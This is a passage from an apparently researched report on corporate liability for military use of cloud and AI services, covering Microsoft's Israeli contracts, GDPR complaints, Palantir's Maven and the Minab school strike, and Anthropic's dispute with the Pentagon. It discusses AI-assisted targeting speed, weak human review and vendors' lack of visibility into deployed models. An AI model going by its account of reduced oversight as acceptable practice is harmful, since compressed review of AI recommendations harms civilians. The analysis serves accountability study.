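1. **Checks before a contract.** Microsoft is strengthening its human rights reviews of national security work before it signs. It says this is already well under way.
2. **Security clearances.** It will look at how it manages cleared employees in certain countries outside the United States, so that they understand how to combine secrecy rules with their work for the company.
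3. **Checks during a contract.** It will periodically review its policies and how they apply when circumstances change, such as when a project grows. This includes rethinking what should trigger extra due diligence in conflict zones.
4. **Guidance for staff.** It will improve training on what customers may not do and on when employees should report a problem.
5. **Ways to raise concerns.** Employees can now report worries about the use of its technology, anonymously if they wish, through a channel called Trusted Technology Review.

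The third change addresses what seems to have gone wrong. Nobody could have foreseen in 2021 everything the military would do with Azure after October 2023, but a company that reassesses its customers when they go to war would have asked about Unit 8200 within weeks. The second change is also sensible, but Microsoft has not explained how new guidance could get around the secrecy laws that bind cleared employees.

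The reporting channel already exists, and staff training on it is due in the 2027 fiscal year. None of the other changes has a published deadline. Microsoft plans to give updates in its annual human rights report but has not promised to let outsiders check its progress. It offers nothing to the people whose calls the unit recorded. That omission follows from its silence about how involved it was, since the Guiding Principles do not require a remedy from a company that is only linked to a harm.

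No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign by Microsoft workers, dismissed the investigation as a sham (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*). Rights groups had made more specific demands before the summary appeared. Access Now's *Microsoft, come clean about your ties to the Israeli military* calls on the company to publish the whole review, carry out due diligence on every contract with the Israeli military and government, and suspend services wherever there is evidence of harm. The groups also wanted to know which services Microsoft had suspended. Microsoft still hasn't said, so outsiders can't tell whether the unit lost its whole archive or a few subscriptions.

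The investigation led Microsoft to cut off a powerful customer, and several managers apparently lost their jobs as a result, so calling it a sham is too harsh. The complaint about secrecy is fair, because Microsoft promised in August 2025 to publish its factual findings and has published only a few sentences of them.

### What Microsoft still supplies

The September 2025 decision covered only some services. Microsoft confirms that it still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI, including translation, and helps the Israeli government defend its networks against cyberattacks. Translation deserves the closest scrutiny because one Israeli officer blamed targeting mistakes on bad machine translation.

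Microsoft also gave the Israeli government emergency help for a few weeks after 7 October 2023, outside its commercial contract, to support the rescue of hostages. It approved some requests and refused others. Rescuing hostages is a lawful aim, and deciding case by case is good practice. But these decisions are also evidence that Microsoft could examine how the government planned to use its technology when the company chose to.

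Microsoft's business with the ministry may be shrinking. Globes reported in May 2026 that the contract was due for renewal at the end of the year and that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. It estimated that the military's computing units had recently moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. If the estimate is right, the military now relies less on Microsoft, which could cut off its service, and more on two suppliers that have promised not to.

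### Exposure under European law

Because Microsoft chose to keep the data in the Netherlands and Ireland, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied more readily than it would have to a data centre in Israel. The GDPR covers personal data that a company handles through its European operations, wherever the people concerned live, so a Palestinian in Hebron can complain about data held on a server near Amsterdam.

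The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Here the Israeli military would be the controller and Microsoft the processor. European regulators could hardly enforce a decision against a foreign army, but they can enforce one against Microsoft. A processor has fewer duties, and Microsoft can argue that it had no right to inspect the files and no reason to think them unlawful. This defence is much weaker for anything it did after the August 2025 report. Microsoft might also argue that a foreign state's security work lies outside the GDPR altogether. The regulation exempts some national security activity, but it is doubtful whether the exemption covers a commercial supplier working for a non-EU army.

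For serious breaches, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year was about $282 billion, so its maximum fine would be more than $11 billion. The maximum is half that for breaches of most of a processor's own duties, and actual fines are usually far below either limit. Victims can also claim compensation from a processor that has broken its duties, which may matter more to Palestinians now that a US Supreme Court ruling prevents them from suing under the Alien Tort Statute.

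On 3 December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which takes the lead in regulating Microsoft because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland. The group acts for several people whose data is at issue, including residents of Gaza and the West Bank, and relies partly on material from whistleblowers inside Microsoft, according to Irish Legal News' *Irish data watchdog urged to investigate Microsoft’s work for IDF*. It alleges that Microsoft Ireland's data processing facilitated war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reported a further allegation that the company helped to remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres. Microsoft disputed the group's claims about how effective the company's own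 inquiries were, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025).

The commission can decide whether Microsoft handled the data lawfully, but it does not try war crimes. It can also demand documents that Microsoft has refused to publish, which may prove the most valuable result. The day after the complaint, it told AFP that it was assessing the matter. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that a year later the commission was still waiting for Microsoft to answer questions about a complaint over an Israeli permit app, parts of which run in Irish data centres. It is unclear whether that complaint is part of the December 2025 one or separate, and the commission has not announced a finding on either.

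The Dutch proceedings are newer. In August 2025 activists occupied the roof of Microsoft's data centre near Middenmeer, and politicians raised the storage of the calls in parliament. It was not until 7 December 2026 that two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Ekō, formally asked the Dutch Data Protection Authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of the same app, Al Munasseq, and to take enforcement action.

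Palestinians use the Al Munasseq app to apply for Israeli permits to work, travel or get medical treatment. Permit holders have to send a selfie with their location switched on to prove that they have returned to the West Bank. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reports that Amnesty International's Security Lab examined a whistleblower's records and found that Microsoft's Dutch servers process the app's monitoring and login functions. The complainants also cite a technical review that found the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, but they present this as a capability and offer no proof that anyone has used it.

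A different defence ministry unit, which administers civilian affairs in the occupied territories, runs the app. It says that the app is entirely voluntary and that Palestinians can get the same services in other ways, but the groups say that applicants have to use it. This matters because consent is valid under the GDPR only if it is freely given, and someone who needs a permit to reach a hospital isn't in a strong position to refuse. The International Court of Justice's 2024 opinion also helps the complainants because it found Israel's restrictions on Palestinian movement discriminatory, as Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* notes.

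Microsoft replied that it takes the allegations seriously and would answer any questions from regulators. It told Anadolu Agency that, for data protection reasons, it doesn't monitor what customers run on its servers. But Amnesty's technologists worked out what the app does on those servers from technical records alone, so Microsoft could presumably have done the same.

The Dutch authority may pass the request to Ireland, since one regulator normally takes the lead on a company that operates across the EU. The groups argue that the Dutch authority can act directly because biometric data has special protection. But that protection governs what companies may do with fingerprints and faces, not which country's regulator handles the case.

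### Notice letters

In December 2025, around the time of the Irish complaint, a coalition of legal groups wrote to put Microsoft and its senior executives on notice that there was a "reasonable and credible basis" to conclude that the company's Israeli contracts contributed to genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. On 7 December 2026, the evening before Microsoft's annual shareholder meeting, groups including the Abolitionist Law Center, Tech Justice Law and the European Legal Support Center sent a second letter. They accused the company of an "unacceptable lack of urgency and transparency", according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). They demanded the full findings on Unit 8200, an independent investigation of all Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli government, and an end to any service that might be contributing to violations.

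Such a letter is not binding. Its purpose is to create evidence of what the company knew and when, because liability under the knowledge standard depends on this. Large companies can argue for years about who received what information, but a letter addressed to the executives establishes what allegation they received and when. Dutch courts counted Frans van Anraat's sales to Iraq after the Halabja attack against him, and prosecutors might use Microsoft's continued services after December 2025 in the same way.

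The comparison is imperfect because the Halabja attack was public knowledge, while a notice letter is an accusation by people who want the company to stop. Executives who read it know that lawyers believe Microsoft is assisting crimes, but the letter alone doesn't prove it. They could reasonably commission an investigation and wait for the result, but ignoring the letter would look like willful blindness.

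How specific the warning is also matters. The coalition's letters cover every contract with the Israeli government, from email to intelligence storage, so Microsoft can learn little from them about which service is helping which crime. The Guardian's August 2025 report gave better notice because it named a unit, a system, a country and a use. Within seven weeks, Microsoft had confirmed enough of it to act. From then on, at least for Unit 8200's archive, the company could no longer say that it didn't know what its customer was accused of or that the accusation was baseless.

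If the purpose standard applies, the letters help a prosecutor much less. Proof that Microsoft received a warning and kept selling translation to the ministry would not show that it wanted anyone to die. The warnings matter most under the Guiding Principles, because failing to act on them could move Microsoft from being linked to abuses to contributing to them. Microsoft did act on Unit 8200's storage, but the permit app was still running on its servers when the second letter arrived.

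## Palantir, Anthropic and the US military's targeting software

Palantir built Maven as a targeting system for the US military, so it cannot say, as Microsoft could, that it rented storage to an intelligence unit and knew little about what went into it. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. On the first day, a US strike hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

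The product was much more directly connected to the deaths here than in the Israeli cloud contracts. But the US military chose the target from its own records. Both companies were also working for their own government, which gives them defences in American courts that a supplier to a foreign army usually lacks. Anthropic had also tried to restrict what the military could do with Claude, and lost the Pentagon's business as a result.

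### From sensor data to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, according to Pirate Wires, at first to have computers search drone video. Google supplied some of the image recognition until its employees protested in 2018. Palantir later took over the leading role and turned Maven into a much broader program. Partly on the account of Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, which Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports, the work goes roughly like this:

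1. Satellites, drones and other sensors collect data, and the military's databases add what it already knows about particular sites.
2. Image recognition software marks objects that might be vehicles, launchers or military buildings.
3. Maven combines everything into a single picture.
4. An officer or the software proposes a target, and staff assemble the intelligence that justifies striking it.
5. Maven suggests which unit could hit the target and with which weapon.
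6. A commander approves or rejects the strike, often with advice from a military lawyer.
7. The unit fires, and analysts assess the damage.

According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, planners can click and drag their way through the program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

Language models are useful for work with text, such as summarising intelligence reports about a site, answering an officer's typed questions or drafting the written case for a strike. Accounts differ on what Claude did in Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that it did not create targets directly but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. A source close to Anthropic said in Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively but that Claude did not draw up target lists. The Decoder, however,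 writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The gap between these accounts may be smaller than it looks, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it. The important question is how much checking the officer does first.

Humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to a military statement in Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets*. In an interview summarised in Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, also denied that AI picks the targets. But he said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours.

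Assuming 40-hour weeks, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, or four hours per strike. The new one takes about 14 seconds per strike. This does not prove that anyone approved a strike in 14 seconds, because planning includes tasks such as assigning aircraft, and other people may have checked the targets beforehand. But each target gets less attention unless the military adds reviewers as fast as the software increases the number of strikes.

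Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, made much the same point to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. He said officers have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, so mistakes will happen.

Accuracy is a separate problem. In 2024 data reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then, but the error at Minab came from an old record, and better image recognition alone might not have caught it.

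### The strike on Minab

With Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

The Minab school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval compound. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported, and the school had its own website. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) says later images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. A US analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note, according to The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles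 Times investigation. The main targeting database still listed the site as a Guards facility when the war began.

O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults.

The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike by 26 November. The investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and an official told Egypt Independent that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. The Associated Press (2026) found in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame, even though the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

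Nearly everything known about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously. According to Chennamkulath, Bloomberg's sources in September described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the military had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

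Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform. The reports leave it unclear whether that platform was Maven, which matters a great deal for Palantir. If it was, Palantir's product displayed the warnings and its users went ahead anyway. If it was a separate system, someone needs to explain why a target with an unresolved warning could pass into Maven and come out as a recommendation.

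Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. This may be right in a narrow sense, because a program that recommends a site based on the customer's own record is working as designed. But designers choose whether a program only displays a warning or stops until someone has dealt with it. A company that advertises 1,000 strikes in four hours has some responsibility for how well targets are checked at that speed.

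According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. It is believable that he did not know, since Claude was running on classified networks, but that also means Anthropic could neither defend its product nor correct it.

Many experts, including Semafor's sources, blame people rather than AI. The law professor Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to deadly US errors that preceded the Iran war, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. The retired general David Petraeus also thinks a human made the final decision. They are probably right that an ordinary record-keeping failure started the chain of events. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government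 on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up the same error. He added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm. Suppliers could offer such features without being asked.

Even if Maven contributed to the deaths, Palantir would be an accomplice only if the strike was a crime. A UN mission found grounds to believe that it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. A mistake generally isn't a war crime, but for some tribunals it has been enough that the attacker was reckless about whether the target was civilian, and ignoring repeated warnings may count as reckless. A prosecutor would also have to prove knowledge, and nothing published suggests that Palantir's managers knew about the school or the ignored warnings before the strike. Negligence,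 the failure to take reasonable care, fits the known facts about Palantir better than complicity.

Later strikes are different because, after Minab, Palantir's managers knew that officers could approve a target based on an obsolete record. They did not yet know of a crime, but under the UN Guiding Principles, knowing that the process was dangerous was a clear reason to insist on changes.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

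Claude reached the military's classified networks through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon that began in 2024. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic accepted most military uses, including intelligence analysis and operational planning, but would not give up its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

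Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. When it refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant mainly for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage US systems. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* reports that the bombing of Iran began one day later, while Claude was still part of Maven.

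The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a private company's rules might interrupt an operation. Pirate Wires reports that the administration had already become more worried about who controlled the technology after an update crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control. Anthropic replied that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with Americans' personal data, and that current models were too unreliable to fire weapons on their own.

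The Pentagon has a good case against letting a supplier veto individual operations, but Anthropic said it had never tried to do that. Its exceptions were conditions of sale, and a buyer who dislikes a seller's conditions can buy elsewhere. The supply chain label went much further than buying elsewhere, because it also pressured other defence contractors to drop Anthropic.

Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the measures before her because they looked like unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. Neither decision restored the business. By October the Pentagon had replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and with open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Sankar, who said the change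 had no operational impact. Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*, that Palantir itself still works with Anthropic.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's deadline and published some of the wording. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of people in the United States. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters, and involve staff with security clearances.

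Google signed a classified agreement in April. According to press accounts, which rely on The Information, it allows use for any lawful government purpose and calls for Google to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

| | Anthropic (refused) | OpenAI | Google (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
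| Surveillance at home | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of people in the US, under existing law | Should not be used for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | Not for fully autonomous weapons | Not where law or policy requires human control | Should not be used for them without appropriate human oversight |
| Control after delivery | None over classified systems, according to its court filings | Own filters, cloud only, cleared staff | Changes filters on request; no veto over lawful operations |

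OpenAI's clause on weapons depends partly on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The "should not" wording in Google's contract is weaker still. Anthropic's exceptions would have stayed in place even if Pentagon policy changed, which is probably why the Pentagon objected to them.

None of these limits would have prevented the strike on Minab, because the children were not Americans and, by all official accounts, a person approved the target. While the companies and the Pentagon argued publicly about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the software was already speeding up ordinary strikes, which all of them were willing to support.

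### Influence and exposure

A supplier that sets limits might gain influence over its customer. It might also learn more about abuses, which would make it easier to hold liable for them. The dispute with Anthropic is some evidence on both points.

Anthropic's influence was short-lived. The military kept using Claude in a war that began the day after the president banned it, so the model was evidently hard to remove immediately, but rivals had replaced it within about eight months. Maven lets users switch models, so no single model supplier has much leverage over the Pentagon. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same exceptions, the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice. The Guiding Principles recommend acting with others for this reason, although competitors that agree on terms may face antitrust risk.

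Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, told the court in March that the company could not see what military users typed into Claude on classified systems and could not switch it off remotely. This was a good answer to the accusation that Anthropic might sabotage an operation, but it also means that the company had no way of finding out whether the military was respecting its exceptions.

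In February, the press reported that part of the dispute stemmed from an Anthropic employee asking Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials took the question as a sign of disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. If the officials' account is right, the Pentagon punished its supplier for asking the sort of question that due diligence requires.

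OpenAI's arrangement should give it more influence and more knowledge. Filters it controls can block some requests, and cleared staff may see patterns of use. If those staff learned of a crime and the company continued its service, a prosecutor would have better evidence against OpenAI than against a company that saw nothing.

Still, the extra exposure is a poor reason to avoid setting limits. A supplier that monitors its customer and stops supplying it on learning of a crime has a strong defence under the knowledge standard, while deliberate ignorance gives little protection. Rules that nobody can check are the worst option for a supplier, because they are evidence that it foresaw the danger but do nothing to reduce it.

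### The defences of a contractor at home

The parents of children killed in Minab could not realistically sue the US government, which is immune from most claims over wartime combat. If they sued Palantir in an American court under ordinary state law on negligence or defective products, the company could raise four overlapping defences.

The *government contractor defence* comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which arose after a Marine pilot drowned in a crashed helicopter. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

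The *combatant activities exception* is part of the Federal Tort Claims Act, the law that lets people sue the US government for some wrongs. It preserves the government's immunity for claims arising from wartime combat. The act does not cover contractors, but several appeals courts have given them similar protection. The closest precedent for Minab also concerns Iranian civilians. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Relatives sued both the government and the companies behind Aegis, the ship's air defence system, which they said was defective. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claims against both in 1992.

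*Derivative immunity* protects a contractor that only carried out the government's lawful instructions. It goes back to *Yearsley*, a 1940 case in which a company building dikes on the Missouri River for the government washed away part of a family's land.

The *state secrets privilege* lets the government keep evidence out of a case if disclosing it would endanger national security, which sometimes ends the suit. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, by six votes to five, dismissed a case against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary. Five men alleged that it had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The majority thought any trial would risk exposing secrets, even though much of the story was already public. Only the government can claim the privilege, but it can step in to help a contractor.

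The Supreme Court narrowed the combat defence on 22 April 2026 in a case against the contractor Fluor. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise him. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the bomb, sued under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit threw out his claims because they arose from combat activities under military command, even though he alleged that Fluor had broken the military's instructions.

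The U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) that this was a mistake, because federal law does not block such a claim where the government neither ordered nor authorised the conduct. Justice Clarence Thomas, for the majority, wrote that any protection for combat extends only to the military's own conduct or decisions. He relied on an example from *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, so the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the ruling as a shift from a categorical rule to an inquiry into specific conduct. Contractors may now reconsider their risks and prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

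For the parents in Minab, much would depend on which fault they blamed:

- If they argued that the military should have updated its database or heeded the warnings, they would be attacking the military's own decisions, and Palantir would almost certainly win.
- If they argued that Maven should not have recommended a site whose record was years old, they would need to know what the Pentagon had specified. If it had approved that feature in detail, *Boyle* would probably protect Palantir. If it had asked only for faster targeting and left the design to the company, Maven would look more like the air conditioner.
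- If they argued that Claude had given an officer a false summary, Anthropic could not easily rely on *Boyle*, which generally does not protect the makers of stock products.

Even against the most promising of these arguments, Palantir would reply that an officer's decision to fire came between the design of its software and the deaths. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, objected that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, demanding sensitive documents and cross-examining commanders. That worry is much stronger for targeting software than for supervising a workshop, and a judge might stop the Minab case for this reason even after *Hencely*. The government could also claim state secrets over Maven's specifications, which a court would need to decide whether *Boyle* applied.

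Under these defences, American tort law may give more protection to a supplier that gives up control of its safety filters, contrary to the Guiding Principles. After *Hencely*, a company that keeps control of its filters could be liable for careless decisions about them, while one that changes them on the government's orders can argue that it followed instructions. The duty to warn in *Boyle*, however, gives a company a reason to find dangers and report them to the Pentagon.

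Defences like these did not keep the Abu Ghraib case against CACI from going to trial, and a foreign judge would not have to accept them.

### Palantir's work for Israel

Palantir's clients include the Israeli military, the Pentagon and the US immigration enforcement agency, according to Interesting Times' *What Palantir Sees* (2025). In January 2024, three months into the Gaza war, the company agreed a strategic partnership with Israel's defence ministry to support its war effort. Neither side has published the contract. Francesca Albanese, the UN Special Rapporteur, reported in 2025 that there were reasonable grounds to believe Palantir had supplied predictive policing technology, military software infrastructure and its AI platform, which combines battlefield data for automated decision-making.

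Palantir has denied any connection with Lavender, the Israeli system for scoring suspected militants. The denial is plausible, since Israeli officers describe Lavender as the army's own program. But it does not address what Palantir's products do for the same army. No public evidence links those products to a particular strike in Gaza.

Unlike Google or Microsoft, Palantir does not play down its military work. In his *Interesting Times* interview, Sankar, who holds a commission in the US Army Reserve, defended the company's work as a patriotic duty. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has repeatedly said he is proud to support Israel. When a protester accused the company in April 2025 of killing Palestinians, he answered, "Mostly terrorists, that's true."

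Karp has said openly that he wants this customer to win. His remarks would not meet the purpose standard on their own, because wanting an army to win is not the same as wanting it to commit crimes. But if prosecutors could show that Palantir's software had assisted a specific crime and that its managers knew, the remarks would make it harder for the company to claim indifference. Frans van Anraat and Bruno Tesch could make that claim by saying that they only wanted to be paid, and a cloud company can make it by saying that it treats an army like any other customer.

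The American contractor defences would help Palantir much less here, because they protect work for the US government. But a suit could still fail if a court could not rule against the company without questioning American foreign policy. The Ninth Circuit dismissed a case against Caterpillar for that reason in 2007, because the US government had paid for the bulldozers that the Israeli army used to demolish Palestinian homes. One of them had killed an American protester, Rachel Corrie. Whether the same reasoning would protect Palantir depends on who pays for its software, which neither the company nor Israel has disclosed.

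## What the companies disclose and how the rest came out

Palantir and Israel's defence ministry announced their partnership but not the contract. Most suppliers likewise confirm that a military customer exists, often after a journalist has reported it, but say little about which unit uses which service. Outsiders learn that mostly from leaked files, soldiers and the companies' own staff.

### What each company has said

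| Company | Has confirmed | Denies or disputes | Outsiders know mainly from leaks, officials or contract records | Outside review made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud, AI and staff time for Israel's defence ministry; storage in the Netherlands; ending some services in 2025 | Building surveillance or combat software for the ministry | The volume of data, the wartime growth in use, the 2021 meeting with Unit 8200's commander | Only Microsoft's short summary of a law firm's review |
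| Google | Nimbus; a classified AI agreement with the Pentagon | That Nimbus is aimed at classified, weapons or intelligence work | The ban on suspension, the coded payments, its own staff's warnings | None known; its consultancy's advice leaked |
| Amazon | Nimbus; Pentagon cloud and AI contracts | Having processes for evading secrecy orders | The same Nimbus terms; Unit 8200's reported plan to move its archive to Amazon | None known |
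| Palantir | Maven; the partnership with Israel's defence ministry | Any link to Lavender; any evidence that its software was at fault in Minab | Maven's reported recommendation of the Minab school site | None known |
| IBM | Dehomag's supplies to Nazi Germany; an AI model for defence planners | That it enabled the Holocaust | Its wartime dealings; its work on Israel's population database | None known; it gave Dehomag's records to two universities |
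| Oracle | Pentagon cloud and AI contracts; a data centre in Jerusalem | Little; its leaders openly support Israel | Individual orders, such as the US Navy's in 2025 | None known |
| OpenAI | A classified Pentagon agreement and part of its wording | Having a partnership with the Israeli military | Israel's wartime use of GPT-4 through Microsoft | None known |
| Anthropic | Claude on classified US networks; the two uses it refused | Being able to see or switch off Claude there | What Claude did in Iran and in the Venezuela raid | None known |

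The companies disclose more about their work for the US military than for Israel's. The Pentagon announces many of its contracts, and work for their own government is easier to defend publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic have said the most about contract terms, probably because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave both a reason to explain themselves.

Many of the denials are as narrow as Microsoft's about surveillance software. OpenAI can say that it has no partnership with the Israeli military because the military bought GPT-4 from Microsoft. Denials worded this carefully are usually true, so what they leave out is worth checking.

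IBM and Oracle have drawn much less scrutiny. Albanese reported that IBM's Israeli branch has run the population authority's central database since 2019, and that the government stores biometric data on Palestinians in it. Oracle lost the Nimbus tender but opened its own data centre in Jerusalem in 2021. Nobody has leaked files from either company to match Google's, so the fact that they face fewer allegations doesn't prove they have behaved better.

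### How outsiders found out

A company's own statements are easy to use against it because it can hardly disown them. They are most convincing when they go against its interests, as when Microsoft confirmed the storage in the Netherlands. Otherwise they are selective, and lawyers have usually reviewed them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit organisation that invites companies to answer allegations and publishes the replies, at least records what a company said and when. Its entry from Middle East Monitor's *Israel/OPT* (2025) includes Microsoft's statement that it believed it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. Four months later Microsoft cut off part of Unit 8200's service.

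Tender and contract records show who bought what, when and for how much. Officials write them before any dispute begins, so they have little reason to distort them. But the records rarely show how the buyer used what it bought. The Pentagon's published cloud terms cover every kind of service but don't show what the Navy stores, and classified contracts are mostly not public.

Leaked files are the best source on secret terms and on what managers knew, because their writers didn't expect outsiders to read them. Most of the case against Google rests on them. But leakers choose which files to pass on, and newspapers seldom print them in full. The files can also record plans that nobody carried out, which may be true of the coded payments. It is also easy to read too much into their numbers. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing that urges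 Microsoft's shareholders to demand better checks, cites at least 635 active subscriptions held by the Israeli military, but that count doesn't show whether a subscription held a target archive or a canteen rota.

Soldiers and intelligence officers are almost the only people who can describe how an army used a cloud or AI service. Most of them speak anonymously and have seen only a small part of the work. An officer troubled by a killing may prefer to blame the software, while a military spokesman would rather stress that a human made the decision. Colonel Dembinsky spoke under her own name, but to an industry audience that wanted to hear how useful the cloud had been.

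Companies have more reason to tell the truth in court papers, because lying in them is an offence. Anthropic probably would not have disclosed outside court how little control it had over Claude on classified systems, though the admission also helped its case. Evidence that a judge or regulator demands is better still, but no case against a cloud supplier over its military customers has yet produced much of it.

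Errors also arise when one outlet retells another's story. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, writes that Israel's defence ministry has used the Nimbus tools to identify Palestinians, citing The New York Times among others. The newspaper's 2024 story was about Google Photos, a free consumer app, which officers used alongside software from the Israeli firm Corsight. The difference matters because Google could have asked questions when it negotiated Nimbus with a government, whereas anyone can open a Google Photos account.

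The Guardian's report on Unit 8200 was effective because it combined leaked files with officers' accounts, both of which Microsoft could then check against its own records.

### Sofia Liguori and the ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, in 2023 and worked on using AI to route power more efficiently through electricity grids. She told Breese she knew nothing about Nimbus at the time and learned of its effects in Gaza while on maternity leave. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team, asked for a discussion of Nimbus and posted news articles on internal channels. She says a senior manager refused the discussion, and that Google deleted posts containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language.

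Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026 convinced the Google DeepMind engineer to leave. She stopped work the next day, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned on 20 October. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) contrasts her objection to existing contracts with the concerns of researchers who quit because they feared AI might one day turn on humanity.

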